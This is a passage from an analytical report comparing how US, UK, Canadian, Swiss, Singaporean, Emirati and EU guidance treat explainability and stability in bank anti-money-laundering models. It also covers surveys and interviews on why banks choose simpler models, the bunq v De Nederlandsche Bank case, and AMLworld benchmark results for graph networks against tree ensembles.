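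The first of validation's three parts is a check of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. A validator can examine the theory behind some models directly, for example by checking that the weights in a logistic regression have sensible signs. For others, the agencies write, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. Because the agencies present these as alternatives, a bank could validate a graph network mainly by comparing it with simpler models. A validator might run the graph network and a tree ensemble on the same month's payments and read the alerts that only one of them raised.

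The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. This works well in lending, where the bank eventually sees who repaid. In monitoring, the bank rarely learns whether a customer was laundering money, so it mostly compares the model's outputs with its own analysts' decisions. A model can therefore score well by missing the same laundering the analysts miss.

The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks stability over time, meaning whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If performance declines, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. The agencies also mention out-of-time testing, another name for the temporal split, as an option during development. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval.

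A bank that buys its monitoring system from a vendor has to do all this with less information, since the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they keep open the possibility of action over violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. This matters for transaction monitoring because the law requires banks to report suspicious activity. A bank may depart from the guidance, but it can still face penalties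 if a badly tested model makes it miss reports.

Advisers at the accounting firm CLA doubt that much has changed in practice. After discussions with regulators, Orman, Fingerson and Leiter write that examiners would still regard periodic validation as sound banking practice, and that a bank that leaves a minor model unvalidated should have documents to support the decision.

### Are monitoring rules still models?

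Most banks' monitoring includes rules, so the exclusion of rule-based processes could remove much of it from model risk management. Professional advisers disagree about how much monitoring the exclusion covers.

The consultancy Stout concludes that basic alert thresholds may no longer qualify as models and may not need full validation, and it recommends that banks reassess which of their anti-money-laundering systems still count. KPMG sees room for "aggressive inventory de-scoping" across bank models in general. Orman and colleagues, by contrast, think that most anti-money-laundering systems still qualify because they use statistical formulas to produce quantitative estimates, and that transaction monitoring, alert scoring and customer risk rating all belong in a bank's list of models. All of these firms sell advice on the subject, so none is neutral.

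According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the withdrawn 2021 statement let each bank decide which of its systems were models, but gave two examples of simple systems that were not: stand-alone tools that flag transactions on a single factor, and systems that add up cash transactions for the legally required currency reports. Many monitoring rules combine several factors, so they were not clearly exempt.

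The wording of SR 26-2 suggests that whether a rule counts as a model depends on where its numbers come from. The rule in the last chapter's example flags an account that receives more than $25,000 in two days from at least three payers. If a compliance officer chose those numbers from experience, the rule is deterministic and has no statistical theory behind it. If the bank set $25,000 because only 1% of similar customers ever receive that much, the rule's design relies on a statistical method, and the exclusion arguably does not apply. Stout itself recommends that banks tune their thresholds periodically and notes that some products now use AI to propose new ones. A bank that follows this advice weakens its case that its rules are not models.

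Even if a bank classes its monitoring system as a non-model, the examiners' manual still requires independent testing, according to *AML Model Validation Requirements* by the software vendor Sphinx. Examiners will still ask whether the filtering criteria are reasonable and whether someone independent has verified the programming.

Still, the exclusion creates a jump in regulatory requirements that matches neither of the two gaps in accuracy. A short rule list and a logistic regression are both transparent, but the rule list may be exempt from model risk management, while the regression, as a statistical method that produces estimates, is exempt only if it is not "complex", a word the agencies do not define. For a bank that now uses only rules, the largest regulatory change may therefore come with its first statistical model, however simple. A later move to a tree ensemble or a graph network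 adds more work of the same kind.

### Explainability in other guidance, and its limits

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the model guidance of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States in September 2025, when SR 11-7 was still in force. Only a couple of these texts mention explainability. The others imply it through requirements that are hard to meet with a model nobody can explain. Under many of them, senior managers are expected to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document each model's theory, logic and limitations, and independent validators have to judge whether the model is sound. Under SR 11-7, business staff were also supposed to be able to question a model's assumptions when its output made no sense.

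These texts also rate models by risk, and more complex models get higher risk ratings. An opaque model in an important use therefore gets a high rating and closer scrutiny, so explainability matters most for the models that are least explainable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, but it is deliberate in the guidance of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which lists lack of explainability as a source of model complexity.

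Banks with opaque models usually turn to post hoc explanations, and the paper lists five limits of these. The table applies each limit to the earlier laundering scheme, in which account O sends money through three intermediaries to account D. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Limit | What can go wrong | Example in an alert on D |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match what the model did | It names D's three payers, but the model reacted to O |
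| Instability | A small change in the data produces a very different explanation | After one extra $50 payment, it names intermediary A instead of O |
| Failure to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a wider population | A pattern that explains alerts on personal accounts fails for companies |
| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two methods name different payers, and nothing settles which is right |
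| Misleading plausibility | A wrong explanation looks convincing | The analyst accepts "many payers" because fan-in is a known typology |

The paper's evidence for the five limits comes from the general literature on machine learning, and its own examples are mostly about credit and insurance.

If a supervisor interpreted the requirements strictly, deep neural networks could fail them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that one cannot conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs. They do not want supervisors to ban such models for that reason, because a ban could keep banks from using better risk management tools. As a first step, they suggest requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much it improves on challenger models in various scenarios.

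They also consider going further by allowing a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would have to compensate with safeguards. These could include frequent tests of stability and repeatability, some of them by outsiders, closer human oversight, and automatic cut-offs that halt the model in extreme conditions.

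This exchange is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to prove that a monitoring model is unambiguously better, because the labels are incomplete and the result depends on which challenger the bank picks and which features that challenger gets. The paper notes an opposing view from the Canadian supervisor OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, who wrote in 2023 that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones, which is close to Rudin's position.

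A paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, describes a more cautious approach in which insurers use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune their traditional models. A bank could do something similar by running a graph network in the background and having staff study the accounts that only the network flags. If staff found a new laundering pattern, they could write a rule or a graph feature for it, and the live system would stay transparent.

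### Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

In Britain, the relevant text is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority issued in May 2023. The regulator expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations, communicate them to the people who use it, and have independent reviewers assess whether models are appropriate. SS1/23 sets out principles for banks' models in general and has no separate standard for monitoring.

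Canada's guideline E-23 goes further on explanation. The 2023 draft expected validators to make sure that the people concerned with a model could understand it, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the draft as requiring that how a model reached an outcome be explainable. OSFI has since issued the final guideline.

The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA wrote in 2024 that people cannot critically assess AI results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. Reproducibility is a form of stability, which FINMA's reviews linked to explainability. When a bank had to justify decisions to clients, employees, auditors or FINMA, the reviewers looked more deeply at explainability. They examined what drove the application and how it behaved under different conditions to judge whether its results were plausible and robust. This applies to transaction monitoring because auditors and supervisors review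 it, even though clients never see the reasoning.

The newest text comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. They apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI, including the generative and agentic AI that the US agencies left out. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle start a year later. According to the Authority's announcement carried by Mondo Visione, the November 2025 proposal listed explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among those controls, each to be applied in proportion to the risk.

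The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates sets the strictest requirement in these texts. Under its 2022 standards, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands the model. Japan's supervisor accepts that validators of such models may have to rely on the best information available, and the old US guidance allowed more use of sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The Emirati rule applies equally to a purchased rule engine with secret thresholds and a purchased graph network. If "fully understood" means that staff can follow the whole calculation, the rule would exclude purchased tree ensembles and neural networks. The standards also require the bank to assess stability when its operating environment changes.

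### The European Union

Until now the EU has set anti-money-laundering rules mainly through directives, which its 27 member states turned into differing national laws. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly in all of them from 10 July 2027 (International Banker, *One Rulebook, One Supervisor*, 2026). Unlike the US guidance, the regulation is binding.

Article 76(5) lets banks make decisions with automated processes or AI systems under three conditions. The first limits the data to what the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which also covers ongoing monitoring. The regulation does not clearly settle whether this includes the pooled data from several banks that some graph networks use, because a different chapter governs the partnerships in which banks share information. In any case, partners may share AI output only if the process had adequate human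 oversight, and a bank must assess a partner's information before acting on it against a customer.

The second condition requires meaningful human intervention in decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer. It does not cover raising an alert. But it would apply if a system automatically moved D into a high-risk group with extra checks, and a person would then have to make sure that the decision was accurate and appropriate. Someone who sees only the score 0.93 can hardly do that, so the condition indirectly calls for an explanation that staff can check.

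Under the third, the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

Two other articles affect what an explanation has to contain. Article 69 bases suspicion on facts such as the customer and their counterparts, the size and pattern of transactions, the links between them, and the origin and destination of the money. Network analysis suits this list because it can capture links and origins, which a model of account totals leaves out. But a score doesn't include these facts, so the analyst has to get them from the model's explanation or the records. Article 77 requires the bank to keep a record of each such assessment and the information it considered, even if it files no report.

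The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) gives the details in guidelines. It set out the aims of its June draft in *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026), and the law firm CMS summarises the contents in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Under the draft, monitoring may be manual or automated as long as it is explainable, regularly tested, documented and proportionate. A bank that used rules instead of neural networks would still have to meet these conditions. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, according to Abbott Pugh's *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026).

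The draft also asked firms to consider whether machine learning would help them detect laundering better, but warned that having the technology proves nothing by itself. Firms that use it would have to explain its role, functioning and outputs to the authorities. They could let software close alerts only where automated analysis found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity. After a material change to the monitoring logic or analytical methods, they would have to follow a documented transition and validation process. CMS's summary does not define a material change. Replacing rules with a graph network surely is one, but monthly retraining of the same network is harder to classify.

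Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An alert sent to an analyst is not such a decision, but an automatic block on an account might be. The preamble to the 2024 regulation confirms that banks may use the automated decision-making described in Article 22, subject to the new safeguards as well as existing data protection law.

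The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems that it lists as high-risk. One entry on the list covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. A monitoring model does not judge creditworthiness, so it appears to fall outside this entry even though the exception does not mention money laundering. A bank that reused its laundering scores in loan decisions could not rely on this argument, and it would also face the ban in Regulation 2024/1624 on using such data commercially. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

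The AI Act also bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A model that scores actual payments and passes its alerts to an analyst seems far from the banned use, though one that relied mainly on customers' age and nationality would come closer to it.

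### Why a suspected launderer is not like a refused borrower

Much of the debate about explainable AI in finance concerns lending. A bank can give a refused borrower a counterfactual explanation, for example that it would have approved the loan if the borrower's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The borrower can act on this explanation or show that the bank had the wrong income.

The same kind of explanation would be useless or harmful in monitoring. Telling D's owner that the system would not have raised an alert if the three payers had been funded from three different accounts would teach the owner how to avoid detection. It would also be illegal, because Article 73 of the EU regulation forbids a bank to tell the customer that it is assessing their transactions for suspicion, or that it has filed or will file a report. The preamble gives two reasons, the risk to investigations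 and the harm to the reputation of people who may have done nothing wrong. With a graph network, an accurate explanation of D's score would also reveal O's payments to D.

Explanations in monitoring therefore go to the bank's staff, its auditors and its supervisors, and to the authorities as a report. These readers can handle more detail than a borrower, but none of them knows the customer's affairs first-hand. The analyst has only the bank's records and the customer's answers to neutral questions. A borrower may notice that an explanation is false, but a customer under suspicion never sees the explanation and cannot correct it. Secrecy removes the duty to explain to the customer, but it also removes a check on errors, which makes faithfulness more important.

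As a partial substitute, the EU regulation lets the customer ask a data protection authority to check whether the bank's processing was lawful. The authority may then tell the customer that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, but the restrictions on access still apply. The check covers compliance with data protection law and is unlikely to reveal that a model's explanation pointed to the wrong payer.

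The hardest cases arise when suspicion leads to a visible decision. If a bank closes D's account after an automated process, Article 76 gives D's owner a right to an explanation of the closure, while Article 73 forbids the bank from disclosing the assessment behind it. The exception for reports covers the report itself, but the regulation does not specify how much a bank must say about a closure that followed from one. A bank could probably give reasons that do not depend on the suspicion, such as missing documents, if they are true.

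### Explanation, stability and bans compared

The table sets out what the main texts ask for on the two points.

| Text | Explanation | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| US SR 26-2 (not binding) | One option for validation | Monitoring for changes over time |
| UK SS1/23 | Users must know the model's limitations; opacity counts as complexity | Ongoing monitoring |
| Canada E-23 (2023 draft) | Model must be explainable and understandable | Ongoing monitoring |
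| UAE standards (2022) | Bank must fully understand third-party models | Monitoring must assess stability by name |
| Singapore (2025 proposal) | Required in proportion to risk | Testing, monitoring and control of changes |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624 (binding from July 2027) | Owed to customers for certain decisions, but not for reports | No specific rule in Article 76 |
| AMLA draft guidelines (June 2026) | Required for all monitoring; owed to authorities | Regular testing; validation after material changes |

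None of these texts forbids graph neural networks, transformers or any other class of model by name, and none requires a transparent model. The Emirati rule on third-party models comes closest to a ban, and its effect depends on what supervisors accept as full understanding. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that guidance could require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, but they offer explanation techniques for black boxes as the alternative.

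On stability, the texts mostly cover change over time. SR 26-2 contains no explicit test of whether two trainings of the same model raise the same alerts, although a validator could ask for one under reliability. The most direct call for repeatability testing in the documents discussed here is in a policy proposal by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. A bank could therefore satisfy the letter of most of this guidance with a graph network that finds as many launderers after each retraining but flags a different set of customers every time.

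## Why banks choose simpler models: surveys, interviews and a court case

Many banks stay with simpler models even though none of the main supervisory texts forbids graph neural networks. The usual explanation is that banks expect trouble explaining more complex models to supervisors or to their own staff. Surveys of financial firms, interviews at Dutch banks and a Dutch court case support this only in part.

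### What British firms told their regulators

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, asked firms how they use AI. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 18 international banks and 19 insurers, and 75% of all respondents already used AI (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024).

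One survey question asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies they used, whether built in-house or bought. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". Each firm gave one answer for all its AI systems, and the median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI. A bank that fully understood 38 of them could reasonably answer "partial" because of one model bought from a vendor. The Bank of England attributes the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models.

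Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses and transformers for 10%, the second-largest share. Random forests and decision trees came next, and linear models were among the smaller groups. Many British financial firms have therefore already moved from transparent models to tree ensembles. The Bank of England doesn't name graph neural networks among the model types. But the figures cover everything from human resources to insurance, so they don't show what banks use for transaction monitoring.

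Among firms using AI, 81% used at least one explanation method, and more than half used at least three. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, and SHAP (64%). In their usual form, both methods rank the columns of a table, which suits a tree ensemble. For account D in the earlier scheme, they would show that fan-in mattered. They would show that O had funded all three payers only if the bank had built a column for that.

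The survey also asked firms how much various factors constrained their use of AI. The first three rows below list the leading non-regulatory constraints, and the rest list regulatory ones. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Shortage of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
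| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| FCA rules on consumers and conduct | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |

Nearly four in five firms called explainability a constraint, but only 16% called it a large one, and more firms had serious trouble finding skilled staff. They also ranked anti-money-laundering and fraud work among the areas where AI already brought the most benefit. Most firms seem to manage the explainability constraint and use AI anyway.

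The two regulators published a new survey on 26 October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, and the regulators warned against direct comparison with 2024. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems. Answers about AI in general therefore now describe language models more than the classifiers that score payments, so they are less informative about transaction monitoring than the 2024 answers were.

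In 2024, 88% of respondents said they monitored their models using accuracy, precision, recall and similar measures, the most common type, while 72% said they tracked robustness and stability. The published results do not separate stability over time from stability across retraining. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms that completed the full survey in 2026 reported ongoing monitoring of their AI.

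### Surveys by industry and vendors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, and the accounting firm EY, in which explainability was the top issue in discussions between firms and regulators about AI. The survey result doesn't show why banks choose particular models, because the topic could dominate meetings whether banks are avoiding opaque models or introducing them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also call poor explainability an obstacle to adoption, arguing that firms would be wary of models whose workings they do not know. That is a plausible prediction, but it is not evidence of how banks have actually chosen models.

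In a 2026 survey, however, 63% of banking executives said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it gave better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one, as Gibson (2026) describes the question in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*. The research company FT Longitude questioned 300 executives in 31 countries in June and July, and the software companies SAS and Microsoft paid for the work, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The survey concerned credit, treasury and risk decisions, where a better model can plausibly improve returns or liquidity. Transaction monitoring earns no return, so the trade-off there is different. The question was also hypothetical, and the respondents are not necessarily the validators who would have to approve such a model.

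Both results can be true, because a bank may regard explainability as a medium constraint and still give up some of it for a large enough gain.

### Interviews at Dutch banks and supervisors

The best evidence on monitoring itself comes from the Netherlands. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) is based on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. The supervisors discussed all three uses, but only two of the banks described their monitoring. Interviewees checked the written reports, and people from all five organisations then met to discuss the conclusions. One of the researchers worked at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor.

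One bank used two algorithms on correspondent banking transactions, which are payments it handles for other banks. One algorithm removed duplicates and the other classified the payments. With each flagged payment, investigators received SHAP output showing which features had contributed most.

The other bank had used only rules. It kept them and added several machine learning models: one to filter false positives out of the rules' alerts, another to score customers for suspicion, and a third to look for unusual behaviour without labelled data. The interviewees said that this had reduced both false alarms and missed cases, and that the models gave analysts more information than the rules had, including the features that mattered most.

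Kuiper and colleagues conclude that explainability had not so far hindered more complex AI in anti-money-laundering work. They also report that supervisors allowed more room for new methods in this area than in any other. One supervisor set no requirements on the type of model as long as the bank could explain it properly, both internally and to the supervisor. It had no written definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each case separately. It asked for explanations because a bank that cannot explain a system may not be in control of its own operations.

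Supervision explains the choice of simpler models much better in credit than in transaction monitoring. The banks mostly used logistic regressions for credit, such as one bank's mortgage risk model with 10 to 15 variables. Staff at that bank expected a more advanced model to perform better but were reluctant to try one because approval would take so long. A new credit risk model had to run in the background for at least three years before approval, and the first bank to introduce a new AI method should expect to wait at least a year and a half. These requirements come from the rules on bank capital, which do not govern transaction monitoring. Generalising from credit would therefore overestimate how much supervisors restrict the choice of monitoring models.

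The study covers only two banks' monitoring systems, in one country, five years ago. Kuiper and colleagues asked about systems that banks had already built, so they would have missed a complex model that a bank had abandoned because nobody could explain it. They do not name the model classes. The use of SHAP suggests that at least one bank had gone beyond transparent models, but neither bank mentioned a graph neural network. The finding therefore counts against the usual account mainly where banks move from rules and transparent models to other machine learning, and hardly at all where they move to graph networks.

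Banks and supervisors also disagreed about what an explanation should include. Kuiper and colleagues asked both sides which of ten types of information mattered to supervisors. The supervisors chose all ten for every use. For anti-money-laundering work, one bank chose nine and partly accepted the tenth, the names of the people involved in building the system. The other bank chose only four: the system's performance, design principles, development process and handling of feedback. It left out the reasons for a particular outcome, although it gave those reasons to its own investigators. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that this bank's interviewees may have known the legal requirements less well. In 2026 the law firm Burges Salmon summarised a global survey that also found fragmented views on explainability and different perceptions of the key risks among regulators, firms and vendors.

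### What self-report cannot show

All of this evidence consists of what people said about their own organisations. The Bank of England and the FCA regulate the firms they surveyed, and the 2024 report thanks those firms' supervisors for their support. The regulators published only anonymous totals, but a firm might still hesitate to admit that it did not understand its models. If so, the 34% figure for complete understanding is too high.

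The 2026 survey was also voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and firms with active AI programmes may have had more reason to respond. No outsider checked whether firms that reported complete understanding of their models could, for example, reproduce one model's scores.

The hardest thing to learn from such answers is why a bank rejected a model. Suppose a bank tests a graph network against its tree ensemble, finds that it catches 1% more cases, and decides against it. A manager may later tell an interviewer that the network was not explainable enough. The manager may be sincere, but the bank might have accepted the same network if it had caught 30% more. To tell whether explainability or the small gain decided the matter, a researcher would need the bank's records of the models it tested, their results and the objections staff raised at the time. The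 surveys and interviews described here contain no such records.

### bunq v De Nederlandsche Bank

Unlike a survey, a court case can test a supervisor's objections, because the supervisor has to prove them. In 2019 DNB issued a formal instruction to bunq, a Dutch online bank, for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, ruled on the case on 18 October 2022.

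The dispute was largely about what a bank has to ask its customers. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of each business relationship, so that it can assess the risks of serving that customer. A bank could ask the timber merchant M what payments to expect, or it could infer from data on similar merchants that several payments of about $9,000 are normal. DNB had objected to bunq's way of screening customers for this purpose, but the tribunal found it acceptable, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains that a bank may use data analysis and statistical research to establish the purpose and nature of the relationship. Its first picture of a customer may rest on assumptions if it can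 still assess the risks.

The technology news site Silicon Canals quotes the tribunal's finding that DNB had not made clear why bunq needed to ask existing business customers more about the purpose and use of their accounts. DNB had therefore also failed to prove a monitoring breach for those customers. This reasoning depends on the information bunq collected, and it does not compare rules with machine learning or set a standard for explaining a model.

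The tribunal agreed with DNB on other points, finding that bunq had broken the rules on investigating the source of customers' money, identifying the ultimate owners of companies, and making stricter checks on politically exposed persons (people with important public functions). DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) begins with these breaches and acknowledges that the tribunal found other allegations insufficiently substantiated.

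Many readers took a broader message from the case. bunq (2022) told its customers that it had won a historic victory for modern technology in the fight against money laundering. Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security* described the decision as allowing a bank to use AI in transaction monitoring. The ruling supports banks that want to replace some questions to customers with data analysis. But it gives little indication of whether DNB would accept a graph neural network in place of a bank's rules, or how much explanation DNB would want.

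On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failings between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the fine concerned four high-risk customer files in which bunq had not sufficiently followed up on signals and irregularities. In the high-risk files it examined, DNB found that staff had looked into alerts too superficially or not at all. bunq also could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. Felix, in *Why Bunq's €2.6M fine casts doubt over AI transaction monitoring*, connected the fine with the bank's technology. This connection is weak, because a bank with a simple rule list could fail in the same way. bunq appealed in November 2025, after DNB had rejected its objection.

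### How good the evidence is for each reason

Supervisors' expectations are a weaker reason to choose simpler models in monitoring than in credit. The Dutch supervisors did not restrict model types in principle, although they gave banks no clear standard in advance. When people from the banks and supervisors met, they named uncertainty about whether supervisors would allow new AI as one of five reasons for its slow adoption. Kuiper and colleagues describe a possible deadlock in which banks wait to hear what is allowed and supervisors wait to see a system before they judge it. The Dutch study gives reasonable evidence of this uncertainty, but it does not show that supervisors were rejecting complex monitoring models. In Britain in 2024, firms that complained of unclear rules most often cited intellectual property (18%), which has little to do with how a model scores payments.

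The evidence for validation cost is somewhat better. The Bank of England and the two main British regulators held roundtables with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. On this account, the delay comes from inside the banks, not from the supervisor. However, the roundtables covered AI in general, and the summary gives no figures for the hours or money involved, so a monitoring team cannot tell from it how much more a graph network would cost to validate than a tree ensemble.

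The Dutch interviews provide little evidence that analysts need simple models, since interviewees at one bank said machine learning gave analysts more information than the old rules did. But the interviewees were mainly developers, model owners, and compliance and risk staff, so they were describing what other people found useful. They also said that separate quality assurance staff judged the quality of the models' output, so an analyst's satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

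Banks may also fear losing cases that the old rules caught. Suppose the rules produce 10,000 alerts that lead to 500 reports, while a new model produces 6,000 alerts that lead to 600 reports but misses 80 of the original 500. The model is better on the totals, but the bank would have to defend missing 80 customers whom its previous system had flagged. If it keeps both systems, it files 680 reports, but analysts may have to review as many as 15,580 alerts. The Dutch bank that added machine learning to its rules made a similar choice, except that one of its models also filtered the rules' alerts. This is only indirect evidence that banks fear missing cases, because the interviewees did not give that reason.

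Fines for gaps in coverage would strengthen this fear. DNB based its 2025 penalty on what bunq had missed in four files. A supervisor can point to a specific launderer the bank missed, whereas fewer false alarms mainly save the bank money. Banks therefore have a good reason to keep old rules running, but this does not explain why they would add a logistic regression to those rules instead of a tree ensemble. Fines were also not among the five reasons given at the Dutch meeting.

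Data quality was one of the three biggest current risks of AI in the 2024 British survey. But the question was about risks, not the choice of model, and poor data harms simple models too. Graph networks may suffer more from duplicate records. If a bank records the outside account O under two names, O might appear as two payers, and the link that exposes D would disappear. Graph features would fail for the same reason, so this is a reason to fix the records before using any network data.

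There is better evidence that the engineering work complex models require deters banks. Participants in the Dutch meeting said that complex systems are difficult to maintain and monitor, and that staff need time to learn both the models and the explanation methods. In the British survey, a lack of talent was the constraint that firms most often called large. In the FT Longitude survey, only 19% of banks monitored changes in their models' behaviour in real time, and only 36% continuously retrained or updated them, according to Gibson. A graph network needs this monitoring and retraining, as well as an up-to-date record of which accounts have paid which. None of the surveys estimated how much the extra work would cost.

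Some banks may have little say over the model class because they buy a finished product. Vendors supplied 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance in 2024, compared with a third of AI uses overall. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material by 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on third-party AI. This is good evidence that vendors influence what banks run. But vendors can also sell graph networks, so dependence on vendors explains banks' use of simpler models only if the vendors' products are simple. The surveys don't report which algorithms those products contain.

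Another reason the Dutch participants gave was that traditional models were adequate for many uses. If that is true of transaction monitoring, it is reason enough for a bank to keep using them. Unlike the other reasons, this is a claim about accuracy, which researchers can test by running simple and complex models on the same payments.

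## Experiments on simulated bank transactions

Banks seldom share their customers' payment data, so most comparisons of simple and complex models use simulated transactions. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša et al., 2023) describes AMLworld, an IBM simulator that many of these comparisons use. On AMLworld data, graph neural networks beat tree ensembles by a wide margin in some experiments and lose to them in others, depending mostly on whether the trees received graph features.

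### How AMLworld produces payments and labels

AMLworld simulates an economy of people, companies and banks. Companies pay salaries and buy supplies, and individuals shop, draw pensions and own shares in companies. The simulator generates their behavior from statistical distributions, some of which are based on public figures such as US tax data on salaries. It uses no real customer records. A few of the people and companies are criminals, who earn money from nine sources, including smuggling, extortion and embezzlement, and then try to launder it.

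Unlike bank labels, AMLworld's labels are complete, because the simulator tags each illicit sum at its origin and passes the tag on with every later transfer, even after the money has mixed with legitimate funds. Suppose the $27,000 that account O sent out in the earlier example came from smuggling. AMLworld would label as laundering O's three payments, the three payments into D, and any payments D then made with that money. It would not label the payments to the timber merchant M.

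The laundering labels also cover payments that no bank could be expected to flag. A simulated crime boss may launder money by paying employees or buying supplies. LI-Large, one of IBM's six published datasets, contains 100,604 laundering payments, of which only 19,461, or 19%, belong to a planted pattern. The rest are disguised as ordinary business. A detector that flagged every payment in the planted patterns and nothing else would have an F1 of about 32% on this dataset.

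The simulator plants eight patterns: fan-in, fan-out, scatter-gather, gather-scatter (many accounts pay into one, which then pays many), cycles, random chains of accounts, and two kinds of layered transfer between groups of accounts. This favours models designed to recognise these patterns. A graph feature that counts cycles matches a planted cycle exactly, and port numbers let a graph network count the accounts in a fan. Real launderers can use other patterns. IBM published the data but withheld the simulator's code so that launderers could not use it to practise, so other researchers cannot change the planted patterns and check whether a model still outperforms the others.

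The six datasets come in three sizes, each with a higher-crime (HI) and a lower-crime (LI) version. Most of the studies below use HI-Small, which has about five million payments, one in 981 of them illicit.

### Boosted trees with and without graph features

Altman and colleagues trained three graph networks on these data: the standard GIN, a GIN with edge updates, and PNA, which summarises an account's neighbours in several ways. They compared these networks with two gradient-boosted tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost. They trained every model on the earliest 60% of payments and tested it on the latest 20%. No model used account numbers as input.

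Both tree models received graph features, and XGBoost had the highest F1 on all four datasets where the researchers could also train graph networks. The tree models may have benefited from more extensive tuning, since their search on the small datasets started from 1,000 settings, while each graph network had between 10 and 50.

Every tree model in this benchmark had graph features, so the results do not show how much those features contributed. Blanuša, Cravero Baraja and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Feature Preprocessor*, also trained the trees on the payment fields alone, such as amount, time and currency. The table combines the two sets of results (F1 in percent).

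| Model | HI-Small | HI-Medium | LI-Small | LI-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, payment fields only | 21.3 | 18.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| XGBoost, payment fields only | 19.8 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| GIN | 28.7 | 42.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| GIN with edge updates | 47.7 | 49.3 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| PNA | 56.8 | 59.7 | 16.5 | 27.7 |
| LightGBM with graph features | 62.9 | 59.5 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| XGBoost with graph features | 63.2 | 65.7 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

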